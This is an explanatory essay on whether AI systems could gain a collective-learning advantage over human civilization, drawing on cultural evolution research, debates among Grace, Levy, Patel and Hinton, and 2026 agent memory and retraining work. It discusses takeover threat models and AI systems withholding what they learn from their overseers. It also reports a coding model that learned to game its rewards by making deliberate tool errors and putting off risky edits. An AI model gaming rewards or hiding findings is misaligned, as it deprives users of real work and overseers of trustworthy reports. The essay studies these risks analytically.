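# Human civilization as the baseline for AI's collective learning advantage

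## The Neanderthal comparison and the terms it needs

Collective learning is the process by which a connected group discovers, shares and keeps knowledge. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to matter more than how clever any single system is, and they cite a precedent from prehistory. Neanderthals had larger brains than the *Homo sapiens* who spread across Eurasia, yet they had almost disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. One explanation is that the newcomers lived in larger and better-connected groups, so a good idea in one band could reach others and outlive its inventor. AI systems can exchange more information than people can, and do it faster, so by the same reasoning they might out-learn people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*.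 Patel compared the people of the future to the Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia, because everyone would be isolated compared with an AI that could take in the whole internet. Henrich found the idea interesting but cautioned that nobody knows exactly what gave the newcomers their edge over Neanderthals.

The obvious objection is that humans today have far more resources than the Neanderthals did. In the Upper Paleolithic, the period from roughly 50,000 to 12,000 years ago that archaeologists associate in Europe with *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals lived in small bands without writing. AI would face some eight billion people, most of them literate, with libraries, laboratories, markets and the internet, who already use AI themselves. Katja Grace made the last point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that "human level"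 is a moving target because people keep acquiring better tools. The objection implies that the human baseline, meaning whatever one compares AI with, must be human civilization with its institutions, records and tools, rather than a lone person. The gap might then be far smaller than the Paleolithic one, though how much smaller depends on what one counts as the gap.

### Cumulative culture and the ratchet

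Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people have built up over generations beyond what any one of them could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the process to four steps. Someone does something in a new way, others learn it from them, the new way works better than the old, and the cycle repeats so improvements accumulate. The process is usually compared to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns in only one direction, because each improvement holds until someone adds the next, perhaps many generations later. The psychologist Michael Tomasello helped make this comparison famous.

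Bitter cassava, a South American root crop, shows how far the ratchet can develop a technique without anybody understanding why it works. The root contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, and a person who only rinses it can eat it without falling ill at once, but the poison builds up over the years. South American populations arrived at a long sequence of steps that removes the danger. In the account Henrich gave Patel, families who processed the root more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and neighbours copied what healthy families did, including their recipes, so nobody had to work out the chemistry. This part is a reconstruction, since nobody recorded it. The evidence is clearer from Africa, where cassava arrived without the recipe and people who ate badly processed roots suffered goitre and slow poisoning.

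Mesoudi and Thornton warn against treating cumulative culture as a threshold that only humans have crossed. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or in fixed pairs, so all four steps were present. But a flight path can only improve until it is straight. Human culture seems to have no such limit, probably because people combine separate lines of technique and turn old inventions to new uses, as when the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors were adapted for ships' rudders. It is therefore more useful to ask which of these abilities AI has, and whether its improvements reach a limit, than to ask whether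 it "has" cumulative culture.

### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) applies this to invention, treating a society as a collective brain in which people act as neurons. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements, and combining ideas that had been separate. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus and travelled among islands, and both arrived at natural selection. How fast a society innovates depends on how many people each learner can learn from, how faithfully learners copy, and how much their results vary.

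A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how these quantities fit together. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, because the skill is hard, and a few do better through luck or error. Let α be the most common shortfall, β the spread of the results, and N the number of learners in contact with one another. With the lopsided bell curve that Henrich chose (a Gumbel distribution), the best skill in the group changes from one generation to the next by an average of

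$$\Delta z = \beta(\ln N + 0.577) - \alpha$$

The skill improves if the result is positive and decays if it is negative, even though everyone is trying to copy the best. If β is 1, a craft with α = 5 needs about 83 people to hold steady, and a harder craft with α = 7 needs about 616.

This formula uses the logarithm of the number of learners, so ten times as many learners adds the same amount whether the group grows from a hundred to a thousand or from a billion to ten billion. In a small band, that amount could decide whether a craft survived. A civilization of billions is far from losing crafts for lack of learners, which supports the objection. But that support is limited because the model follows a single skill and leaves out how people combine ideas. Mesoudi and Thornton note that models with recombination often produce exponential growth in the number of cultural traits. City data that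 Muthukrishna and Henrich cite also show patents and inventors rising more than proportionally with population.

The Inughuit of north-west Greenland look like a real case of decay. According to *Introducing the North Water*, they no longer had bows and arrows, kayaks or leisters (pronged fishing spears) when outsiders reached them in 1817. One visitor counted 140 of them in the 1850s, and another counted only a hundred a few years later. Then some 16 people, led by Qillarsuaq, arrived from Baffin Island. *Living in an oasis* dates their arrival to the early 1860s. The immigrants taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with the bow and spear salmon, as one of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903. Small numbers and isolation are a plausible cause of the original loss, but this is not proven. It is clearer that the immigrants restored skills the Inughuit had lacked for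 at least four decades.

Laboratory results are consistent with the model on this point. Muthukrishna and colleagues started one experiment with a generation of experts and varied how many people each newcomer could learn from. With fewer teachers, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level.

Muthukrishna and Henrich describe literacy, radio, television and the internet as growth in the same collective brain, and think people are still far from the point where more connection stops helping. If so, the human baseline was rising before AI arrived and has room to rise further.

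AI would seem to have the advantage in copying fidelity, since a computer file copies perfectly. In the simulation behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned socially could enter cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions only if fidelity exceeded 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Populations that began by learning alone needed nearly perfect fidelity. But Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, point out that each of the three factors can also do harm. Very faithful copying can reduce the differences that recombination depends on, and dense contact encourages conformity. Henrich raised the same worry about AI with Patel, saying that a population of near-identical systems might make too few useful copying mistakes, which is how many innovations began.

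### Models, weights and running copies

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training. In the first stage of training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward good answers and successful work on tasks. Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. To run a copy, a company loads the weights onto chips and gives the model a task, and it can run thousands of copies at once on different tasks. An AI collective is many such copies, of one or more models, that share what they learn.

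Copies of one model do not automatically meet the last part of that definition. They share everything from training, but by default they share nothing they learn afterwards. Suppose one copy spends hours on a program that keeps crashing and finds the cause. The finding is held only in that copy's context, the running text it works from, and the weights do not change. When the job ends, the finding is lost unless the copy has written it to a file that other copies consult, or the developer later trains on the record. The shared file is much like a laboratory notebook, and people can read it too. Further training builds the lesson into the weights of every later copy, which no school can do for its pupils, but people cannot read the lesson in the weights.

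Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* relies on both copying and sharing. It describes hypothetical companies that copy their best AI workers "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact" and then merge what the copies later learn. Copying a trained model is already routine, but merging what many separate copies have learned without losing any of it is harder. Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

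### Three kinds of learning gap

A collective learning gap between two groups can be a difference in their stock of knowledge, how fast they learn, or their access to what the other group knows. The stock is everything a group has learned and can still use, whether it is stored in heads, texts, tools or institutions.

Imagine a town with 1,000 techniques that discovers 10 new ones a year, and a camp in the hills with 400 techniques that discovers 40 a year. They have no technique in common, they never discover the same thing twice, and neither forgets anything. The town leads on stock and the camp leads on speed. If they never meet, the camp draws level after 20 years. Access changes the picture much sooner, as their stocks after ten years show:

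| Who can learn from whom | Town | Camp |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither from the other | 1,100 | 800 |
| The camp from the town, but not the reverse | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| Both, but the town absorbs only 25 techniques a year | 1,350 | 1,900 |
| Both, with nothing to slow them | 1,900 | 1,900 |

The camp makes discoveries four times as fast as the town in every row. Whether it also ends up with more knowledge depends on access and on the town's uptake rate, the speed at which one group absorbs knowledge that the other already has. With open books and quick readers, a large difference in discovery leaves no difference in stock at all. (The example holds the speed of discovery fixed. If a bigger stock gives a group more to recombine, one-way access would also make the camp faster, and the second row would look worse for the town.)

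Whether AI is ahead of humanity can also depend on which sense is meant. A model trained on a large part of the public internet starts with much of what people have written down, but lacks much of the knowledge they keep in workshops, habits and working relationships. It might discover things faster than people in one field and still trail civilization as a whole on stock, so someone who thinks AI has overtaken humanity and someone who denies it could both be right. The most dangerous arrangement for people is the one in the second row, where AI systems learn from everything people publish while their own findings stay private or pile up faster than anyone can absorb them.

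Writers on the comparison take roughly three positions. Grace and the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) stress that human power comes from shared culture, so AI has to outdo a civilization, though both allow that AI could draw on culture too. Patel expects copying and merging to give AI a lasting advantage. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats large models as a way for people to use what other people have accumulated, and rejects the picture of two rival learners.

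They disagree about how large the Paleolithic gap was and whether AI can gain from culture as humans once did. Patel himself relayed a doubt about the second point to Spencer Greenberg (2024) in *Human evolution and AI evolution*. The researcher Quintin Pope had argued that AI training already retains the equivalent of culture from one model to the next, which leaves less room for a sudden jump. The other disputes concern what AI has added to knowledge so far, how fast people take it up, and whether even a small gap could displace them.

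## The view that AI must outdo a civilization, not a person

Many arguments about the danger of AI start from a comparison with other animals. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, and the survival of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. If people build an AI more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace replies that intelligence is the wrong explanation of human success. The philosopher Neil Levy gave much the same reply six years earlier in *The Earthling’s Secret Weapon* (2016). Both accept that AI may become more intelligent than any person, but they doubt that this alone would let it overpower a civilization.

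### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice is a genius living in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in America today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced Bob's comforts, but it was the intelligence of Alice and of everyone who lived between the two of them. Bob also finds it much easier to work with other people. Alice's best opportunity was an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet. In outline, the argument is:

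1. People are powerful mostly because they share their discoveries, save them up over generations and coordinate with one another. The intelligence of any one person contributes little.
2. A machine that only matched one person's intelligence, with no access to what others had learned, would therefore be about as powerful as Alice.
3. To be as powerful as a genius living today, it would need what such a genius gets from society, including shared knowledge, tools and people to trade with.
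4. Even then, a machine twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good. It could earn a larger share of the technology that already exists, but one individual adds almost nothing to the total.
5. Accomplishments on the scale of a society come only from something that works on the scale of a society.
6. So passing the intelligence of one person is the wrong bar for judging whether AI could overpower humanity.

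Levy supports the claim about shared discoveries with better evidence than the story of Alice. He opposes what he calls the "Martian model", after the film *The Martian*, whose hero survives alone on Mars by solving one scientific problem after another. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a scholarly version, in which humans spread over the Earth because only they have a general intelligence that can cope with unfamiliar problems. If this intelligence were enough, smart and well-equipped newcomers should be able to work out how to live wherever other people already do.

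In 1846 ice trapped two British ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, and the crews were well prepared. Every man died, although the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. Just over half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters on the island by learning from the Netsilik, whose techniques a newcomer could hardly have guessed. Inuit of the central Arctic stretched, scraped and moistened caribou skins, then stretched them again and sewed them into parkas that held heat but let moisture out. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, and the walls did not melt. The comparison is imperfect, since Franklin's expedition had 129 men to feed and Amundsen had a crew of six.

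The Burke and Wills expedition, which set out to cross Australia, is a clearer example. In 1861 Aboriginal people gave its members cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers looked down on their hosts and refused further help, but they gathered nardoo themselves, then ground it and mixed it with water as they had seen the Aboriginal cooks do. They missed the step of roasting the seed cases before grinding them. The food satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

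Human children seem prepared for this kind of problem. Levy describes an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello in which an adult used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adult. Levy takes this as a sign that copying local methods has served humans better than improving on them by reasoning. The same habit would have saved the explorers, and it protects people from the poison in cassava.

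These cases show that intelligent people can fail for lack of local knowledge, but not what a far greater intelligence could work out alone. Levy admits this, pointing out that humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly. Still, he doubts that AI could do without culture even if its designers gave it faster processors and left out human biases. Even a choice of restaurant can involve price, distance, the weather and endless other things, so any thinker, however fast, needs shortcuts to decide what to ignore.

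### What a machine gets from reading

Levy wrote in 2016, when the latest sign of progress was a program that had beaten an expert at the board game Go, that no machine had anything like general intelligence. That has plainly changed. More importantly, Levy imagined that engineers would build intelligence first and that the machines might acquire culture afterwards, whereas developers trained language models on the written record, and much of the models' ability comes from it. A language model is more like an explorer who has read every surviving account of how the Netsilik lived than like Franklin. Levy's warning about machines that rely on processing power without culture therefore does not apply to the systems people have built.

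Language models also weaken his suggestion that designers could leave human biases out from the start. A model that learns from human writing can absorb the biases along with the facts, which makes it more like a member of the culture it learned from.

Levy considered AIs that read all the books and newspapers, "all conveniently digitized for easy access". He thought this would put them ahead only if the world stopped changing, because otherwise a copy of what people knew at one moment goes out of date. A language model's training data also goes out of date, but this only delays the model's access to new knowledge, because it can search the web for newer work and its developers can train a successor.

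A harder limit, which Levy raises in a footnote, is that reading gives a machine the whole of a culture only if know-how, such as how to sew a watertight seam, comes down to facts that someone could state. Jason Stanley has argued that it does, but Levy disagrees. If Levy is right, machines could still acquire the know-how, but they would need suitable bodies. Grace adds that people also inherit knowledge through habits, personal teaching and objects. A factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down and the owner doesn't know it.

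Some of this missing knowledge is easier to supply than the footnote implies. The need to roast nardoo can be stated in one sentence. The explorers didn't know it because nobody had told them, but a language model that has read about their deaths already does. Knowing by feel when the flour is fine enough, however, takes practice. AI systems can practice work that is done on a computer. When developers reward a model for getting programs to run, it can learn ways of finding faults that no programmer has described. It cannot learn to grind seed or repair a pump this way without a robot or a very good simulation. So know-how helps humans keep their lead much more in workshops, kitchens and laboratories than in software.

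### One system or many

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to show what a single mind can add to a large effort. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, among them. Grace thinks some individuals may have saved the project a great deal of labour, but she suspects they were mostly the people running it. She estimates that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than a person to make even better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

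Suppose the project took 100,000 people three years, which is 300,000 years of work. One AI system that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years, while ten thousand copies of it would need three years if they could divide the work perfectly. Grace's example is therefore a good answer to fears about a single system, but not to fears about ten thousand copies. She does not claim otherwise, and writes that AI systems which are together more capable than a large number of people could still make great progress.

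Her argument also has an exception, because in some kinds of work the result depends on the best individual. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, then human society cannot solve a ten either, and the first AI to do so overtakes all of society by being slightly better than its best member. The exception has limits, because mathematicians who build on one another's partial results can solve problems that none of them could have solved alone. Still, it is no longer hypothetical and matters more now than when she wrote, because AI systems have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

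In her largest concession, Grace says her best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, though she stresses that this is a guess. If she is right, AI may be even better placed to compete with people than the argument from individual intelligence implies, and she grants that the mistake she has identified might then make little difference to the outcome.

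The concession leaves intact her account of human success and her conclusion that a single, somewhat superhuman system has no obvious way to replace the work of a hundred thousand people. But it removes most of the reassurance. If power comes from shared knowledge and coordination, machines that are good at both are a more serious rival than a machine that is merely clever. An AI collective is the kind of society-scale entity that her argument requires, and its owners can enlarge it by buying chips.

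Grace points out elsewhere in the essay that how large AI's advantage would have to be is an open question. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could. Between those extremes, the answer depends on how much thinking AI does in total, how fast that amount grows and how much of it serves the AI systems' own ends. Developers are unlikely to stop at systems that are only somewhat better than people, so an argument about such systems may apply only briefly.

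Grace also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, where several readers stressed how many AI copies there could be. One listed four advantages that AI copies would have over a human organization: they would think faster, multiply quickly, work together more coherently and communicate by sharing their weights. The reader also asked how long the atomic bomb would have taken if everyone on the project had possessed the skills of von Neumann, Einstein and the most experienced engineers. Another observed that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Anyone with enough computing power to train a model can therefore run a great many copies.

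Their case against the picture of the lone genius is convincing, but their version of the Manhattan Project, staffed by von Neumanns, is too optimistic. Much of the real project's labour went into building and running the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. The von Neumanns might have chosen better designs and wasted less effort on failed ones, but they would still have had to build the plants and wait for the plutonium. Sharing weights is also less powerful than it sounds, because one copy's weights do not include what the others have learned.

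Grace had argued that the usual case for alarm about AI would apply equally well to corporations, which also pursue goals that do not quite match humanity's and have abilities far beyond any individual's, yet people mostly keep them under control. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied differently, saying on Twitter that humans do not combine into superintelligent corporations. If they could, he added, he would want somebody to give those corporations good values.

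This view is compatible with people becoming powerful by working together, so Soares and Grace can both be right. A hundred thousand people can build a bomb that none of them could build alone, because most of the work divides into parts. But they don't become one mind that can hold the whole problem in view, and some problems may need that. The real disagreement is over whether AI copies would combine any better. One commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* gave reasons to expect that they would. Employees' interests often conflict, more so as a company grows, and employees can refuse to do something objectionable. Large conspiracies among them also tend to leak. The commenter assumed that AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. That is plausible for copies of one model with the same goals, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes, with no colleague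 from a different background to notice them.

### Selling knowledge or keeping it

People would fall less far behind even a large AI collective if it shared what it learned. Grace expects such sharing, at least while AI is only moderately more capable than people. Most of what anyone has today comes from trading with the rest of society. A household does much better by selling its labour and buying what others make than by trying to develop its own technology. For the same reason, she expects people to sell the intellectual work of AI systems, so that most of it becomes part of society's shared knowledge. The systems' owners would keep the proceeds and probably pay the systems nothing, which would slow any build-up of power by the systems themselves. She thinks people might also deny the systems legal rights and social access, which would be a separate obstacle.

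A household is a poor model for the companies that develop AI. Few households have discoveries worth hiding, but companies often keep trade secrets. They can also sell a product without sharing the knowledge behind it. A chemical company can sell a new glue for decades without telling anyone how to make it. A customer who pays for a language model to repair a program gets the repaired program and may learn something by reading it, but the weights that produced it usually stay with the developer. If the developer then trains its next model on records of such work, it gains some lasting skill that it can copy from jobs that each gave a customer one answer.

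The case for selling is weakest for discoveries that help to make further discoveries. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train the next model at half the cost. Its owner could sell the method to competitors, but might earn more by keeping it secret and using it to train better models, which could make further discoveries and extend its lead. A better bread recipe is still worth selling because it does not help its owner to find more recipes. Grace's household would reason differently if its private technology helped it to invent more technology.

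Some forces also support her view. Competitors can take products apart, staff change jobs, and scientists want credit for what they publish. Levy notes that, according to the historical and archaeological record, innovations have often spread even between hostile groups. Companies will probably sell most of what AI produces and keep much of what it learns in the process. The resulting gap in access would at first be between one company and everybody else, with people on both sides. It would become a gap between AI and humanity only if the company's own staff could no longer follow what their systems had learned, or if the systems began to withhold it from them.

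### Whether AI would value human variety

Levy expects AI to develop cumulative culture of its own and sees no obstacle in principle. Writers who fear runaway growth in intelligence imagine machines that design better machines, which in turn design better ones. Levy suggests that a "cultural ratchet" could operate alongside or instead of this process. AIs might adjust their rules for choosing which innovations to copy from one another. They might also simulate many versions of a practice, let them compete, and adopt the winner in a fraction of the time a human society would need. His argument requires only that some cultures solve more problems than others, as our own does compared with fifty years ago. It doesn't require ranking whole cultures.

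He nevertheless thinks that such AIs would have a reason to keep people around. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which makes them bad judges of their own theories but good at finding faults in everyone else's. A scientific community can therefore get closer to the truth than its members could alone, provided that they really disagree. Groups without real disagreement fall into groupthink or adopt more extreme versions of what they already thought. AIs would face the same danger. Human cultures have many different opinions and assumptions to draw on, so AIs would want people to survive, and to live well enough to explore questions that interest the AIs.

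This argument depends on people being a better source of variety than the AIs could make for themselves. In the body of the paper, Levy says that AIs might try to simulate cultural diversity, but that it "may be more efficient" to use real diversity. In the conclusion he admits that a simulation might serve them better than preserving actual diversity, and says that only detailed modelling could show how likely this is. His reason for AIs to protect people therefore rests on an estimate of which option is more efficient, and he offers no figures for it.

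Language models have made the estimate look less favourable to people. A developer can already instruct copies of a model to argue from dozens of different points of view, or train several models on different material. How much real variety this produces is uncertain, because copies playing different parts still have the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots, so human disagreement could well remain useful. But that would not protect everyone. A few thousand well-chosen researchers might supply all the disagreement that AIs could use, and the existing written record might supply much of it without any living people. Being useful also would not give people any control over what happened to them. An AI whose goals had little to do with discovery might not care about better ways of discovering things.

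Levy says human culture would be more valuable to AIs if people did not fall too far behind. He argues that even ignorant dissent can improve a group's decisions, but informed dissent is better. His argument for protecting people is therefore strongest while the gap is small. He hopes it will stay small because people could also use the AIs' innovations, many of which would be built into tools and surroundings. But he concedes that these innovations might do people more harm than good, and that AIs might then outpace them.

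## The view that copying and merging give AI a lasting advantage

Patel expects AI to outpace people even if no single system is smarter than the best of them. In the 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines companies where future AI systems hold every job, including the managers', and the advantage comes from copying them and merging what they learn. This seriously challenges the argument from civilization, because libraries and the internet are good at spreading what people write down but much worse at spreading skill.

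### Copying a worker, then a company

A company with an excellent AI engineer needs only more chips to get another, whereas it would have to find or train another human engineer. Patel asks what Google would be like with a million copies of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired engineers. Because a company pays to train an AI once and spreads the cost over every copy, it can afford an education that would be too expensive to give one person, including doctorates in every relevant field and close knowledge of all the company's software. It can also copy a small team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

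An AI system's know-how is in its weights, so copying the file passes it on even if nobody can put it into words. Levy doubted that reading could ever pass on know-how. The first system still has to acquire the skill, which is hard for work done by hand, but its copies don't have to learn it again.

Patel extends the idea to whole companies, borrowing from the writer Gwern Branwen. A successful company cannot reproduce itself because it is made of people, and its way of working decays as they come and go. An AI company could copy itself into a dozen markets, keep the versions that did best and copy those again. But it would rely on customers and profits to show which versions did best, and nobody can speed those up much. Patel accepts that even a very efficient company needs this slower outside check, or its plans will drift away from what anybody wants.

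Patel also relies on Henrich's work for the claim that large populations produce more ideas. Henrich's formula supports only part of this. Exact copying removes the loss α, so a skill that one copy has does not decay. But increasing the number of learners from a thousand to a million only about doubles the gain per generation, from about 7.5β to 14.4β, where β is the spread of their results. If the million copies are similar enough to halve that spread, the gain is only 7.2β, slightly less than that of the original thousand. The formula describes people imitating a craft, so it is a rough guide here, but it shows that similarity among copies can cancel the benefit of having more of them.

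### A chief executive who knows everything

Merging is the more ambitious half of Patel's argument. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, relies on filtered reports, dashboards and meetings, and cannot follow what hundreds of teams are doing. Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", a central AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and then absorbs what they have learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. He expects this to bring "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The copies might send written summaries, exchange the numbers that models use internally, or have specific insights edited directly into the central model's weights.

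Merging what many copies learn could be valuable for rare problems. Suppose an unusual tax problem comes up once in 100,000 cases. An accountant who handles 10,000 cases in a career has about a 10 percent chance of ever seeing it. A million AI copies that handle one case each will see it about ten times, and if they merge what they learn, every copy gains that experience. Additional copies help less with common problems, since the millionth copy to prepare an ordinary tax return learns almost nothing new. Human accountants can also publish their unusual cases, but most don't, and their colleagues don't read everything.

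In a footnote, Patel gives a reason not to merge everything. Having to express a thought in a limited number of words forces the thinker to work out what matters. Copies that sent one another their complete internal states might no longer do this.

### Hinton's argument from shared weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, has given the best-known technical argument for the advantage of merging. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), explained how thousands of identical copies can learn together:

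1. A developer runs exactly the same model on many different chips.
2. Each copy reads different data.
3. Each copy works out how it should change each of its weights to fit what it has read.
4. The copies average these proposed changes, one weight at a time.
5. Every copy applies the same average. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from all the data.

People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another because no two brains have the same wiring. Even if one person could see the strength of every connection in another's brain, those values would be useless in their own. A pupil has to learn by imitating what a teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "slow and painful", and whatever the teacher has not passed on disappears when the teacher dies. A developer who has stored a model's weights can run it again on new chips even if every machine that ran it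 has been destroyed.

Hinton has put numbers on the difference. In an interview with Steven Bartlett in June 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second. A year later Hinton told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, in a passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. One such exchange would therefore equal

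$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{100\ \text{bits per sentence}} = 10^{10}\ \text{sentences}$$

or ten billion sentences. A person speaking at 10 bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. Hinton told Bartlett that AI systems are "billions of times better than us at sharing information", although the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* has "millions of times". An estimate that can shrink a thousandfold between talks is an illustration and not a measurement.

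The estimate also counts the bits sent, when it should count the information they convey. Suppose one copy reads a page of thirty sentences, which by Hinton's figures holds about 3,000 bits. The copy computes a change to each of its trillion weights and sends the changes to the other copies. The others have the same weights and the same learning rule, so they could have computed the same changes from the page. The trillion bits therefore contain no information beyond the page's 3,000. For this page, the exchange conveys as much as thirty sentences, not the ten billion that a trillion bits would suggest.

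Merging reduces how much each copy has to read. If a thousand copies each read a thousand different books and average their changes as they go, every copy learns from a million books after reading only a thousand. A thousand scholars who divided the same library would each know a thousand books well and would have to hear about the rest. This is still an enormous advantage for the copies, but its size depends on the number of copies, not the number of weights. Hinton's own claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person fits this smaller ratio much better than it fits "billions", though one person is the wrong baseline.

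Averaging can also dilute a lesson. If only one copy in a thousand encounters a rare fault in a pump, averaging divides that copy's proposed change by a thousand. Developers can compensate by showing the model the example many times, but someone has to notice that the example is important.

Finally, the copies have to match. Suppose two tiny networks each have one internal unit that responds to cats and another that responds to dogs, but in opposite order. Both networks work, but if someone averages their weights, both units in the merged network respond equally to cats and dogs, so it cannot tell cats from dogs. Two large models that started from different random weights differ like this throughout. Anthropic and Google could not pool what their models know by averaging them, and neither company could average an old model with a successor of a different design. The weights of copies of one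 model also diverge when the copies work separately for months, and a plain average then keeps less of what each has learned.

### What copies in use share in 2026

Hinton's procedure is a fair description of how developers train models, but it usually doesn't apply once a model is in use, because the weights stay fixed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Copies in use can still pass information to one another in several ways.

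| Route | What passes between copies | When another copy can use it | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Text | Within seconds | Yes |
| Shared memory file | Notes on facts, methods and mistakes | Once it is saved and the other copy looks it up | Yes |
| Scheduled review of many sessions | A reorganized set of notes | After the next review | Yes |
| Retraining | Changed weights | Within hours in one coding product, but after weeks or months for most models | No |

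Shared files became an ordinary commercial feature during 2026. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, from April, describes file stores that several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) can use at the same time without overwriting one another's work. In May the company added a process called "dreaming". Chatbots already condense long conversations to save space, but only one conversation at a time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, dreaming goes through the records of many agents and finds patterns that no single agent could see, such as a mistake they all keep making. The output is plain text, and Alex Albert, a product manager at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that "we're not changing the model itself through dreaming" (quoted in Claw Times).

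Written notes can improve agents' performance a good deal. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested them on 97 simulated banking requests, each of which an agent attempted four times. All the agents could search about 700 documents of bank policy, and some also wrote a short rule into a shared memory after each attempt. With these notes, the open-weight model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its original success rate when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 25 to 40 percent with corrections. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, so notes can carry lessons between models whose weights cannot be averaged.

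Tablan and colleagues work for the company that sells the memory system, and their test favored it because the agents met the same requests again. Remembering an old answer is easier than applying a lesson to a new problem. Even so, with corrections Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 requests it had failed to solve without memory, which is far from merging experience without loss. Tablan and colleagues also cite work by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an AI's running notes lost 60 percent of the facts.

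Retraining comes closer to what Patel has in mind. The company Cursor makes a programming tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so what the model learns from users in the morning can reach every user by the evening.

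But it cannot learn much from any one of them. The rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs huge batches to make progress, and the gains were small. In a comparison with the earlier version, users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned bad habits. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had tried to use a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make such errors when it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems, but they show that merging experience can spread bad habits to every copy as fast as good ones.

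Computing power limits retraining, but according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the greater obstacle is that a changed model loses its certification. Before a company relies on a model, people test it, try to make it misbehave and sometimes have outsiders approve it. The results apply only to that exact set of weights, so if the weights change every day, someone has to repeat the checks or do without them. Tablan and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills the model already had.

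Researchers are working on models that update themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model identifies which of its 27 billion weights to change and then changes them. Downes thinks people may come to see the paper as a turning point. The researchers tested the method by having models repair damaged versions of themselves, and larger models did better. The result is promising for Patel's argument but does not yet amount to merging, because restoring an old skill is easier to check than absorbing a new one from a messy workplace.

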